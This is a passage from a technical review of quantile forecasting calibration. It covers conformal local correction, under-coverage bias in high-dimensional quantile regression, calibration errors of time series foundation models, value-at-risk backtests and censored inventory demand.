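A chain can also keep its wrong model and correct the forecasts afterwards. The conformal correction from held-out data adds the same constant to every forecast, so it cannot fix both forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low. *A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification* (Cao, 2024) computes a separate correction for each new case from the held-out cases most like it.

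1. Train a quantile model once on the whole training set.
2. For a new x, find the m calibration cases whose features are closest to x.
3. Take the τ-quantile of the errors Yᵢ − q̂(Xᵢ) among those m cases, with the usual small-sample adjustment, and add it to q̂(x).

The method can set m by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest pinball loss on calibration cases left out of the correction.

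In one of Cao's examples, the true quantile is 2x + 2 for positive x and 4|x| + 2 for negative x, and the fitted model is 3|x| + 2. The model forecasts 11 both at x = 3, where the true quantile is 8, and at x = −3, where it is 14. Local corrections can lower the first forecast by 3 and raise the second by 3.

The method works if the model's errors are similar for similar cases. The errors themselves may be large. Cao writes κ for a bound on how much q̂ − q_τ can differ between two cases in the same neighbourhood. Let U(c) and L(c) be upper and lower limits, valid at every x, on the probability that the outcome lies within a distance c on one side of the true quantile. Coverage at x then differs from τ by at most

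U(c + κ) + exp(−2m·L(c)²)

for any c > 0. A larger neighbourhood increases m, which shrinks the second term, but it usually increases κ as well. As the amount of data grows without limit, the best neighbourhood shrinks to a point under Cao's conditions.

The bound gives conditional coverage, which no useful method can guarantee for every distribution when features vary continuously. Cao obtains it by assuming that κ is small and that outcomes are dense enough near the quantile. This part of the guarantee is therefore not distribution-free, although the paper describes the framework that way, and users do not know κ, U or L. The bound is also loose. At τ = 0.9, only a tenth of outcomes lie above the quantile, so L(c) is at most 0.1. With m = 50, the second term alone is at least 37 percentage points. If the 50 errors came from the same distribution as the new one, coverage would vary between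 calibration sets with a standard deviation of only about 4 points.

In practice, the definition of "nearby" matters a lot. Cao uses Euclidean distance, which weights every feature equally. If a neighbourhood contained equal numbers of steady and volatile shops, the local correction to the pooled level would be about zero, and the chain would still stock 125.8 in both kinds.

### How much local calibration gained

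Cao tested the method with linear quantile regression, two kinds of gradient boosting and a quantile network. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each of two simulated settings had 2,000 cases, ten features and normal noise, and the correction used the 50 nearest calibration cases. Local calibration helped most with the quantile network at level 0.25 in one setting, where it cut the pinball loss by 38.6%.

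That figure probably reflects poor training more than a class of networks that excludes the truth. With standard normal noise, even the true 0.25 quantile has an expected pinball loss of 0.318, so a correction could remove 38.6% of the loss only if the uncorrected network's loss was at least 63% above this minimum. A moderately large network could approximate the true function well, but the network had only about 1,500 training cases, and Luo and colleagues considered 1,000 too few for their deep networks. Local calibration is still useful here because it corrects forecasts whatever the source of their errors.

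The other data set has more than 17,000 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, with features such as hour, season and temperature. Here the correction used the 20 nearest calibration cases. The table gives the reduction in pinball loss.

| Model | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | 37.1% | 46.1% | 47.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 19.6% | 25.6% | 21.2% |
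| Quantile network | 1.4% | 3.5% | 5.8% |

Rentals peak in the morning and again in the early evening, which a linear function of the hour cannot represent, so the linear model had the most to gain from calibration. The network could already represent the pattern and had the best results overall. Calibration narrowed the gap between the weaker and stronger models but did not close it, so it was a poor substitute for a better model.

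Two features of the test limit how well its results apply to a business. Cao repeated it 50 times with 90% of the data for training and calibration, which suggests random splits. If so, the calibration set often included the hours just before and after a test hour, which a company forecasting next week would not have. Cao also tested no level above 0.75. With 20 neighbours, a forecast at level 0.95 depends on the largest error among them, and at 0.99 the adjusted correction is infinite.

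### Whether a larger network solves the problem

A natural response to misspecification is to use a bigger model. If the true quantile function is smooth, the approximation error of a network shrinks towards zero as the network grows. In that sense, a large enough network removes misspecification, but the sample size and the choice of features still limit its accuracy.

A small wrong model can beat a larger right one when data are scarce. Suppose the two shops have standard deviations of 10 and 12. One pooled level is biased for both shops and costs about 0.13 a day more than the right levels, however many records the chain has. Separate sample quantiles avoid this bias, but each uses only half of the data. By the large-sample formulas, separate levels become cheaper only after about 105 days of records from each shop. With standard deviations of 10 and 30, this happens much sooner, because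 the bias of the pooled level costs 7 a day.

Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) also warn that a correct model with many parameters may do worse in a finite sample than a simpler wrong one. Early stopping reduces this danger for a large network, but only by limiting how much of the network's flexibility training uses, which brings back some of the bias the extra size should have removed.

Missing features are a harder limit to overcome, because neither a larger network nor a longer record supplies them. If nothing in the chain's records distinguishes the shops, a network of any size can at best learn the pooled level, which costs 42.1 a day instead of 35.1.

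Angrist and colleagues give a formula for how omitting a feature changes the coefficients in linear quantile regression. The coefficients without the feature equal those of the included features in the full model, plus the coefficients from a weighted regression of the omitted effect on the included features. For the two shops, the model that includes the shop has a constant of 112.8 and an effect of 25.6 for the volatile shop. Without the shop, only the constant remains, so the weighted regression reduces to a weighted average of the effect. The volatile shop gets 50.6% of the weight, and the constant becomes 112.8 + 0.506 · 25.6 = 125.8.

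Inaccurate records cause a smaller loss of the same kind. Suppose the shop's name is wrong on one record in ten, in both the past data and the new cases. The best possible forecasts are then 114.3 units where the record names the steady shop and 136.6 where it names the volatile one. The average cost is 37.3 a day, so the errors remove almost a third of the saving that correct names would bring, and a larger network cannot recover it.

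Held-out data would help the chain choose between models that use the same records, since the cheaper model has the lower pinball loss, but they would not reveal a missing feature. If every model costs about 42 a day on new cases, the chain cannot tell from these figures whether demand is too variable for any model to do better or whether a column missing from its records would lower the cost to 35.

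## Simulations in which the true quantile is known

A researcher who simulates demand can answer the question that the chain could not, because the rule that generates the data determines the true quantile at every x and the lowest possible cost. The researcher can therefore measure how far q̂ lies from q_τ, the coverage at a single x, and the excess risk, none of which can be measured from real data. Drawing many data sets from the same rule also shows whether an error comes from one unlucky sample or recurs in nearly all of them. If the researcher chooses a true quantile function that the model can represent, any remaining error comes from the finite sample or from training.

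### Too little coverage from a correct model

Even a correct linear model tends to cover too few new outcomes when it has many weights relative to the data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved this for an outcome that is a weighted sum of d normally distributed features plus independent noise. They let the number of features and the number of cases n grow together at a fixed ratio. For a level τ above 0.5 and a small ratio d/n, the coverage on new cases approaches roughly

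τ − (τ − ½) · d/n,

whatever the shape of the noise, provided its density is smooth. With τ = 0.9 and ten cases per feature, coverage is about 86%. The shortfall appears in nearly every large data set, so it is a bias and not bad luck.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, simulated this setting with 300 cases and standard normal noise, drawing 100 data sets for each number of features. With one feature, the miss rate matched its 10% target. The bias was visible with 15 and 30 features, and with 90 the miss rate was more than twice the target. The table compares the short formula with the equations it is derived from, solved here for normal noise.

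| Features (300 cases) | d/n | Miss rate by the short formula | Miss rate by the full equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.05 | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 | 0.3 | 22.0% | 24.3% |

Bai and colleagues checked the theory with 100 features. In this model the coverage of a fitted rule can be calculated exactly from its weights, so they did not need test cases. The simulated coverage agreed very closely with the full equations for ratios up to 0.5.

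With ten cases per feature, about 10% of new outcomes fall below the fitted 0.05 quantile and about 10% fall above the fitted 0.95 quantile, instead of 5% each. The interval between the two therefore contains about 80% of new outcomes instead of 90%.

### Why the training data look better covered

The counting property of linear quantile regression guarantees that about the right share of the training outcomes falls below the fitted surface. The share is less accurate for new outcomes because fitting moved the surface towards each training outcome.

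Gibbs and Candès (2025), in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions*, describe the pull by comparing the fit with and without a given case. If the case's outcome lies in a certain band around the surface fitted without it, adding the case moves the surface to pass through that outcome. The band extends further above the surface than below it, in the ratio τ to 1 − τ, because the pinball loss pulls upwards with strength τ and downwards with strength 1 − τ. A fraction d/n of the cases falls inside the band.

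Take τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, and suppose that outcomes are spread evenly across the band. The trained surface then passes through 10% of the training outcomes. These pull on it with strengths between −0.1 and 0.9, or 0.4 on average. The upward and downward pulls balance when 5% of outcomes lie above the surface and 85% below:

0.05 · 0.9 + 0.10 · 0.4 − 0.85 · 0.1 = 0.

Only 5% of the training outcomes are misses, but nine tenths of the outcomes on the surface, or 9% of all training outcomes, would have been above it if they had been left out of the fit. A new outcome does not affect the fit, so in the same position it is a miss. The miss rate for new cases is therefore 5% + 9% = 14%, as the short formula predicts. Gibbs and Candès derived their description of quantile regression by informal calculation and state it as a conjecture, but it matched their simulations with 400 cases very closely.

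Bai and colleagues trace the same bias to errors in the weights, which make the forecast too high for some cases and too low for others. The effects on coverage do not cancel, because demand is less dense above the quantile, so extra units add less coverage than missing units remove. In the steady shop, a stock level five units too high covers demand on 96.3% of days and one five units too low covers it on 78.3%, for an average of 87.3%. They prove that, for levels above 0.75 and under symmetry conditions, any estimator with small errors in its weights and the correct constant covers too little, by an amount proportional to the squared error. An error in the constant can raise or lower coverage, but in the linear model with normal features it never outweighs the effect of the weights.

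### A stricter level

The simplest correction is to train at a higher level than the one wanted. Setting the short formula equal to the target τ and solving for the training level gives

(τ − d/2n) / (1 − d/n).

For τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, the short formula gives 0.85/0.9, or 0.944. Gibbs and colleagues write the denominator as 1 − d/2n, which must be a slip, since it gives 0.895 and would lower the coverage further. Even 0.944 is slightly too low, because the short formula is an approximation, and the full equations give about 0.956.

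Both formulas assume a linear model with independent noise, so Gibbs and colleagues choose the level from the data instead. They look for the level at which leave-one-out coverage, the share of cases covered when each is left out of the fit, equals τ. Computing this directly would take 300 fits for each level tried, but they prove that one is enough. The solution of a quantile regression includes a number for each case that measures its pull on the surface. A model fitted without a case on the surface would cover that case if its pull was downwards, but not if it was upwards. The leave-one-out coverage is therefore the share of cases with zero or negative pull.

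In their simulations, this adjustment restored coverage for d/n up to 0.1 but failed for larger ratios. The training level cannot exceed 1, and a fit at a level just below 1 already lies on or above every training outcome. With 90 features and 300 cases, the full equations imply that even this fit covers only about 76% of new outcomes, hardly more than the ordinary fit at 0.9. They also imply that no training level achieves 90% coverage once d/n exceeds about 0.11.

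### A constant shift and a penalty

Another correction fixes the constant term at some value c, again chosen by leave-one-out coverage, and fits only the other weights. Unlike the split conformal correction, which adds its constant after the fit and needs held-out cases, this one uses every case in the fit, but the other weights can adapt to the constant. At ratios of 0.3 and above, the search almost always chose the largest value allowed, ten times the standard deviation of the noise, and coverage was still too low. Larger values did not help, probably because once c is much larger than the outcomes, the other weights grow in proportion to it and the surface covers the same share of new cases.

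Both corrections work at high ratios if training also includes a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This keeps the weights smaller, so the surface bends less towards individual outcomes. A strong enough penalty could restore coverage without changing the level, but Gibbs and colleagues found that this usually shrinks the weights too much. Adjusting the level and the penalty together gave the smallest error in the weights at every ratio they tried. Several combinations of level and penalty give the right leave-one-out coverage, so their method picks the one whose misses are least related to any single feature.

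With the penalty, both methods kept the miss rate near 10% for 200 cases and a wide range of dimensions. Their guarantee is weaker than that of conformal prediction because it holds only as n and d grow, and the proof assumes a linear true relationship, normal features and a ratio below 2/π (about 0.64).

The same three authors' earlier conformal method, which refits the regression with the new case included, does not require the true quantile to be linear or the sample to be large. But it draws a random threshold for each forecast to reach exactly 90% coverage. In a simulation with 40 features and 200 cases, the average forecast varied by a factor of almost 2.5 with the draw, and the miss rate ranged from about half to more than twice the target. Their 2025 paper replaces the random threshold with a fixed one estimated from the training data. Coverage stayed accurate, but each new forecast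 still takes far more computation than applying a fitted formula.

### Excess risk and the size of a network

Simulations with a known truth have mostly measured how accurate neural networks are and how much computation they need. Shen and colleagues, and separately Brettin and Zanna, compared network designs, with the size of each network held fixed or tuned beforehand. Han and colleagues varied the size to see whether the trade-off between approximation error and stochastic error appears in practice.

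They generated demand from three functions, each with features spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and standard normal noise:

- The square-root function is 2√x, with one feature. It is infinitely steep at zero.
- The logistic function is a smooth S-shaped curve in one weighted combination of four features.
- The additive function of four features is the sum of an exponential, a squared term and an absolute value, which has a kink.

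Han and colleagues trained networks of each size on 100 samples and estimated the excess risk on 100,000 further cases, at quantile levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With 256 training cases and networks of depth 4, the excess risk for the square-root and additive functions fell and then rose as the layers became wider. For the logistic function it rose with width throughout. They suggest that even the smallest network could represent so smooth a function almost perfectly, so extra units only added stochastic error. Varying the depth at a width of 128 units also showed a trade-off.

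Choosing a somewhat wrong network size raised the excess risk only slightly. With 1,024 cases, many combinations of depth and width came close to the minimum. Han and colleagues advise starting with a sufficiently wide network and then trying different depths, partly because the number of weights grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth.

Han and colleagues also increased the sample size n and recorded the lowest excess risk over a range of network sizes. It fell roughly as a power of n. The exponent was close to 1 for the logistic function and smaller for the other two functions. An exponent close to 1 means that doubling the data nearly halves the excess risk. This fits the theory, in which less smooth functions need more data, though Han and colleagues do not expect a simulation to reproduce the exact rates, because those rates describe the worst function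 in a class.

These results slightly overstate how well the networks would perform in practice, because Han and colleagues chose the best network size by its excess risk, which depends on the true quantile. A company would have to choose by the loss on held-out cases and would sometimes choose the wrong size. Poor optimisation may also explain part of the rise in excess risk for large networks, although Han and colleagues tried many training settings to limit this effect.

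### From linear models to deep networks

The noise in these network simulations has the same spread for every x, so the true 0.75 quantile is always the median plus 0.67. A network that learned the median well would have to learn only one more number. The chain's problem is harder because the spread differs between shops, and levels such as 0.95 are also harder. Conclusions can also change with how the data are generated. In one linear simulation, *A PyTorch Framework* reports that forcing quantiles into order tripled the error compared with sorting separate fits. In *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction*, the best jointly trained, ordered network beat separate networks in 26 of 27 simulated settings.

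The under-coverage theory assumes equally special data, with a linear truth and independent normal features. Bai and colleagues tested it on less artificial features, using 139 columns from a survey of medical spending and generating the outcomes from a fitted linear model with normal noise. With five cases per feature, coverage at level 0.9 was 87.0%. This is too low, as the theory predicts, but the short formula gives 82%. The survey columns may overlap so much that they act like fewer features, or training may have stopped short of the exact minimum. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

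How far the formula carries over to deep networks is an open question, and Bai and colleagues leave non-linear models to future work. The number of weights cannot simply replace the number of features. A network with four hidden layers of 128 units has about 50,000 weights, and with 256 training cases the formula would give a negative coverage, which is impossible. Bai and colleagues also prove a result for linear models that have far more features than cases and are trained until they reproduce every training outcome. If the noise is symmetric, coverage on new cases is then close to 50%, whichever level the user asked for. A network that memorises its training data would have the same problem.

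Early stopping keeps a network away from that extreme, but no formula gives the remaining shortfall. The corrections for linear models do not transfer directly, because the proof that one fit yields the leave-one-out coverage relies on a convex loss, and a network's loss is not convex in its weights. Computing leave-one-out coverage for a network would mean retraining it for every omitted case, so in practice a user has to measure the shortfall on held-out data.

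## Tests of calibration on real forecasting data

Real data contain only one outcome per case and not the true quantile, so a tester has to choose a group of cases and check whether the share of outcomes at or below their forecasts is close to τ. This check does not detect errors that cancel out within the group.

### Choosing the groups

The widest group is all the test cases together, and coverage over this group estimates marginal coverage. A model can pass this test without being useful. *t₀* (2026), a report on a forecasting model, points out that a model would pass if it ignored recent events and always predicted the series' long-run distribution. Over all test cases, the coverage of the report's own model was within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level at each of eleven levels. Its two intervals were too narrow, with coverage 1.6 and 2.2 points below the stated levels, because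 small errors at both ends of an interval can add up.

Measuring coverage within smaller groups comes closer to testing conditional coverage. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two common ways to form the groups. One sorts cases with similar features into clusters and averages the clusters' absolute coverage errors. The other searches for the slab of feature space, the region between two parallel planes, that has the worst coverage.

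Both methods find errors even in a perfect model. In groups of 50 cases, a correct forecast at level 0.9 has an average absolute coverage error of about 3.4 percentage points by chance alone. Searching for the worst slab exaggerates this error because it selects the group where the chance error is largest.

### The 2019 benchmark

Romano and colleagues tested conformalized quantile regression on 11 public data sets, including medical spending, bicycle rentals and the strength of concrete. They randomly split each data set 20 times and aimed for 90% coverage. The table gives averages over all the splits, with interval lengths in units of the average absolute outcome.

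| Method | Coverage | Interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile network, unadjusted | 88.5% | 1.49 |
| Quantile network, conformal | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Quantile forest, unadjusted | 92.6% | 2.23 |
| Quantile forest, conformal | 90.3% | 1.41 |

The adjusted network covered more outcomes with shorter intervals, although it had only half as many cases for training. Romano and colleagues suggest that this is because the correction narrows intervals that are too wide, and because the adjusted version could also tune the quantile levels used in training. The unadjusted network's coverage fell short by only 1.5 points on average, but they cite other work in which the coverage of quantile networks ranged from the intended 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings.

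The random splits also made the calibration and test cases exchangeable, which last month's and next month's records need not be.

### Forecasting models that need no fitting

Time series foundation models are a harder test, since users apply them to series outside the training data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five such models, all with quantile outputs, on six data sets ranging from heart rates recorded every second to monthly patent counts. For each quantile level from 0.1 to 0.9, they took the absolute difference between the level and the share of outcomes at or below the forecast, then averaged the nine differences. This calibration error is 0 for perfect coverage and 50 percentage points if every forecast lies above every outcome.

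The error was at most 5 points in 20 of the 30 combinations of model and data set. On the patents data, it was 15 to 26 points for every foundation model. A classical linear model, ARIMA, had errors of 13 to 25 points across the six data sets, and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately on each data set, had errors of 6 to 24. ARIMA and N-BEATS had only about 700 time steps per series for training, so the comparison is fair for short records but may understate how well they would do with longer ones.

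Pinball loss alone would have hidden some of these differences, because it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. On a data set of blood glucose readings, ARIMA had the lowest pinball loss of all the models, but its calibration error was 14 points, compared with 3 to 5 for the foundation models, and its intervals were about twice as wide as most of theirs.

Adler and colleagues also tested whether quantile outputs are the reason for good calibration. They kept each of the five networks fixed and trained new output layers for it on the same training set. Layers that output quantiles, a Student-t distribution or a mixture of several distributions had nearly the same calibration error on every data set. A single normal distribution did worse, and its intervals were consistently too wide. A flexible distribution can therefore be as well calibrated as quantile outputs, although quantile outputs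 have practical advantages in training.

Calibration suffers when a model has to forecast further ahead than it can in one pass. Many models then treat their own forecasts as observations and continue from there. Adler and colleagues found that all models used this way were overconfident in 256-step forecasts. One method continues separately from each predicted quantile. When it advanced only 16 or 32 steps at a time, its intervals often fell short of their stated coverage by more than 15 percentage points. Simulating many complete paths worked better but took more computation.

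### Errors that cancel between forecast steps

In an hourly forecast for the next 48 hours, a model can be too cautious at some of the 48 steps and too confident at others. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measures these errors for 14 models on 55 configurations of GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with data on energy, traffic, weather, sales and other fields. A configuration is one data set at one sampling interval, such as hourly or daily.

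For a quantile level τ, let p_h be the share of outcomes at or below the forecast at step h. The study compares these measures, each averaged over the levels 0.1 to 0.9:

- Pooled error: the absolute value of (average of p_h over all steps) − τ.
- Per-step error: the average over all steps of |p_h − τ|.
- Value-conditional error: the average over steps and cases of |c_h(q̂) − τ|, where c_h(q̂) is the share of outcomes at or below the forecast among cases in which the model predicted the same value q̂ for that quantile at that step.

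Suppose that at level 0.9 a model covers 95% of outcomes at the first step and 83% at the second. Average coverage is 89%, so the pooled error is 1 point, but the errors at the two steps are 5 and 7 points, so the per-step error is 6. The pooled error cannot exceed the per-step error, and the per-step error cannot exceed the value-conditional error, because each finer division gives errors less chance to cancel.

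The table gives the results for eight of the models in percentage points, averaged over the 55 configurations.

| Model | Output | Pooled error | Per-step error | Error at the worst step | Value-conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | quantiles | 5.1 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | quantiles | 6.4 | 9.2 | 16.5 | 12.3 |
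| TimesFM-2.5 | quantiles | 7.4 | 10.1 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| Moirai-Large | mixture of distributions | 4.8 | 7.8 | 15.8 | 12.3 |
| TabPFN-TS | probabilities of value ranges | 6.3 | 8.7 | 15.4 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | probabilities of value ranges | 10.2 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | simulated paths | 14.7 | 16.8 | 24.1 | 19.6 |

Across the 14 models, the per-step error was on average 40% larger than the pooled error. Sundial was the least reliable, and its 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. Models with quantile outputs were among the better calibrated, but the Moirai models, which output a mixture, were just as well calibrated. Calibration also varied more among the quantile models than between the best of them and Moirai.

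The two studies report similar pooled errors for the two models they share, TiRex and Chronos-Bolt-Base. Averaged over Adler and colleagues' six data sets, the errors are 5.6 and 5.8 points, compared with 5.0 and 5.1 in the 2026 study. Both studies also find that a mixture can match quantile outputs. Adler and colleagues call the models well calibrated based on pooled errors, but the 2026 study finds larger errors that pooling hides.

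On the hourly Seattle traffic speeds in GIFT-Eval, Moirai-Small had a pooled error of only 0.8 points but a per-step error of 9.8. Its coverage varied with the hour of the day, with errors of up to 38 points that largely cancelled in the pooled figure. Adler and colleagues started their forecasts at different times of day, so errors of this kind would partly cancel even in their results for a single step.

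Some of the 40% is noise, since coverage varies from step to step by chance even if the model is equally good at every step. To test this, the study resampled whole series and adjusted the resampled data so that every step had the same coverage. The difference between the per-step and pooled errors was larger than chance would explain in 82% of the combinations of model and data set. On the 21 configurations with short, medium and long tasks, the difference also grew with the length of the forecast, from 1.7 points at about 49 steps to 4.7 at about 737.

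### Errors that depend on the predicted value

This study's closest measure of conditional coverage is its value-conditional error. When Moirai-Small predicted high air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile instead of 10%. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion on Seattle's roads, 29% of the recorded speeds were above its 0.9 quantile, again instead of 10%. In both cases, outcomes tended to be less extreme than the forecasts. The errors had the opposite sign when the models predicted low pollution or fast traffic, so average coverage looked good.

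Few cases share exactly the same predicted value, so the study measures this error by fitting a curve for coverage as a function of the predicted value. Because the curve is required never to fall, it can detect forecasts that are too extreme, for which coverage rises with the predicted value, but it may miss forecasts that are not extreme enough. The case studies are therefore weak evidence that models are usually too extreme.

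The fitted curve also shows patterns when the data are pure noise. To estimate the size of this effect, the study shuffled the records of hits and misses among series without moving the forecasts. On data sets with at least two series, the value-conditional error exceeded the per-step error by 3.1 points on average, and chance would produce about half of that excess. The rest was statistically significant in 65% of the combinations.

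Outcomes that often take the same value, such as daily sales of slow-selling goods, cause a different problem. If a spare part sells nothing on 79% of days, its true median demand is zero, and demand is at or below that median on 79% of days instead of 50%. A perfect forecast then has a coverage error of 29 points at the median. Leaving out every data set in which more than 5% of outcomes share one value hardly changed the study's averages, but a retailer with many such products could not assume that a large coverage error meant a poor forecast.

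Even a value-conditional error of zero would not rule out the failure of the chain's pooled stock level, because the pooled model predicts the same value for both shops.

### What one correction can and cannot remove

A common way to recalibrate such models is to relabel their quantiles. If 14% of recent outcomes exceeded the predicted 0.9 quantile, recalibration relabels that prediction as the 0.86 quantile and uses a higher predicted quantile as the new 0.9 quantile. Formally, it replaces q̂_τ(x) with q̂_g(τ)(x), where g is a nondecreasing function. Isotonic recalibration sets the new label of each quantile to the share of held-out outcomes at or below it. Unlike the conformal correction, which adds the same amount to every forecast, relabelling changes forecasts more where the model's predicted spread is larger.

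Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic speeds in Seattle covered only 77% of later outcomes. In the earliest part of the data, 5% of outcomes fell below its predicted 0.021 quantile and 5% fell above its predicted 0.975 quantile. Using those two quantiles as the interval endpoints raised coverage of the later outcomes to 91%.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* also proves that some such function g reduces the pooled error to zero if pooled coverage changes continuously with the level. It proves too that no g can reduce the per-step error below half the difference between the original per-step and pooled errors.

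The example with 95% coverage at one step and 83% at another, against a target of 90%, shows why the limit holds. Moving to a higher quantile raises coverage at both steps, so the first stays at least 5 points too high. Moving to a lower quantile reduces coverage at both, so the second stays at least 7 points too low. The average absolute error over the two steps is therefore at least 2.5 points whatever the function. This is half the difference between the original average absolute error, 6 points, and the error in average coverage, 1 point.

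The theorem's third part shows that correcting the pooled error can raise the value-conditional error by almost 50 points, but the increase mainly exposes a failure that the measure had missed. In the construction, the model predicts the same median in two situations. In one, every outcome lies below it, and in the other only 2% do, so pooled coverage is 51%. Correcting it to 50% requires a quantile level at which the two predictions differ. The value-conditional measure then evaluates the two situations separately, and it rises from 1 point to 50. The correction does little harm, because coverage in the two situations only changes from 100% and 2% to 100% and 0%.

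### Recalibration on later data

To imitate real use, the study fitted the corrections on the earliest 20% of each series' forecasts and tested them on the rest. This part used the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecasts. Where each series had only one forecast, the study held out 20% of the series instead.

| Error | Change, earliest forecasts held out | Change, random forecasts held out |
|---|---|---|
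| Pooled | −37% | −67% |
| Per step | −19% | −35% |
| Value-conditional | −15% | −24% |

Random selection mixes the calibration cases with the test cases in time, so its results are unrealistically favourable. With the earliest forecasts held out instead, the per-step error improved in only 62% of combinations of model and data set. The columns probably differ because the series changed over time, which no correction fitted to past data can predict.

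The correction helped most for models whose errors were large and similar at all steps and predicted values. It removed 51% to 62% of the pooled error for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, and 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. For Moirai-Small on hourly Seattle traffic, it raised the per-step error on later data from 10.5 to 11.7 points. Removing errors that vary with the step or the predicted value would take a correction that also varies with them, such as a separate function for each hour of the day.

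Recalibrating extreme quantile levels requires held-out data at those levels. In a test with four models, the average error at level 0.99 was 5.3 points without recalibration. Isotonic recalibration fitted only on levels 0.1 to 0.9 doubled the error to 10.6, because the fitted function has no data beyond 0.9 and stays flat there. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with two parameters, reduced the error to 2.7. When the fit included level 0.99, isotonic recalibration did best, with an error of 1.7.

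The foundation models in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) do not output quantiles below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the paper compares methods that build 95% intervals from a model's recent errors and update them as outcomes arrive. Its main measure is coverage over a moving window, which can reveal a month of poor coverage that the average over the whole record would hide.

Foundation models need no training on the user's own series, so all of it can be used for calibration, as *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out. According to the survey, the main obstacles to calibration are dependence between successive outcomes, changes over time, and related errors at different forecast steps.

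### Counting breaches of value-at-risk

Banking has its own tradition of coverage tests, called backtests. A breach is a day on which the loss exceeds the value-at-risk (VaR) forecast, and the first question is whether breaches occur as often as they should. For N breaches in T days and a permitted rate α, Kupiec's test computes

2 · [N · ln(N/(αT)) + (T − N) · ln((T − N)/((1 − α)T))]

and rejects the model, at the usual 5% significance level, if the result exceeds 3.84.

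The test is lenient when breaches are rare. Over 250 trading days with α = 0.01, the expected number of breaches is 2.5 and any number from 1 to 6 passes, so a model can pass with more than twice the permitted breach rate. With α = 0.05 and 1,257 days, about five years, the passing range is 49 to 78 breaches, or 3.9% to 6.2% of days.

Breaches should also be spread out in time, because several in one week can do more damage than the same number over a year. Christoffersen's test of independence checks whether a breach is equally likely after a day with a breach and after a day without one. It compares coverage in two groups, using the previous day's result as the feature that separates them.

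*Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance* (2025) applied both tests to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 2020 to 2024, with α = 0.05. GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility, had 130 breaches in 1,257 days, about twice the permitted rate. A linear model whose parameters change over time had 75 and passed Kupiec's test, but its breaches clustered, so it failed the test of independence. A neural network had 68 and passed both tests. It predicted the mean and added a spread based on its past errors, so it was not a quantile network.

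An early test of quantile networks on the same index gives less information about coverage. Chronopoulos, Raftapostolos and Kapetanios (2021), in a paper also called *Deep Quantile Regression*, compared such networks with linear quantile regression over 2,000 days. They reported that the networks reduced the root mean squared difference between the forecast quantile and the actual return by 60% to 98%. This measure favours forecasts close to the mean rather than the quantile. For normal returns with mean zero, replacing the true 0.01 quantile with a forecast of zero would reduce it by 61%, although returns would fall below that forecast on half of all days.

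A gain of 98% is also suspicious because no forecast made in advance can have a root mean squared error much below the standard deviation of returns. The linear model's errors would have to be about 50 standard deviations, which suggests a fault in the benchmark. On average pinball loss, which is the right measure, the networks did better in most comparisons, but the linear model did better in several at levels 0.01 and 0.05. Neither root mean squared error nor pinball loss measures how often returns breached the forecast quantile.

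*Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (Pasricha and Kanniainen, 2024) tested Google's TimesFM on the S&P 100 index and its member companies, over more than 8.5 years of data that the models had not seen. After further training on share returns, TimesFM's ratio of actual to expected breaches (losses larger than the forecast value-at-risk) was consistently closer to the ideal of 1 than that of the traditional methods. On pinball loss, it was only about as good as the best econometric model.

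A ratio close to one has the same limitation as a small pooled error, because a forecaster can have too many breaches in a crisis and too few in quiet years and still have about the right total. *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk* (2026) identifies this as a central difficulty in forecasting VaR. Checking for it requires many breaches in each kind of period, and a single crisis rarely has enough. At α = 0.01, a correct model would have about one breach in 100 days of crisis.

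## Field trials and deployed inventory systems

A retailer that orders thousands of products every week can test its forecasts by using them to order some products, keeping its old rule for the rest, and comparing how much stock piles up and how often products sell out. But a shop records only what it sold, which can differ from what its customers wanted, a problem that temperature records and share prices do not have.

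### Sales records that hide demand

Suppose the steady shop, with a mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, stocks 100 units on half of its days and far more than it needs on the others. On a quarter of all days it sells out, and its recorded sales are 100 even though demand was higher. A quantile network trained on these sales would estimate the 0.9 quantile as 108.4 instead of 112.8. Leaving out the sold-out days gives 110.4, which is still too low because all of those days had high demand. If the shop uses the first estimate and stocks 108.4 every day, the 0.9 quantile of its sales will be exactly 108.4, so retraining on those sales would not correct the error.

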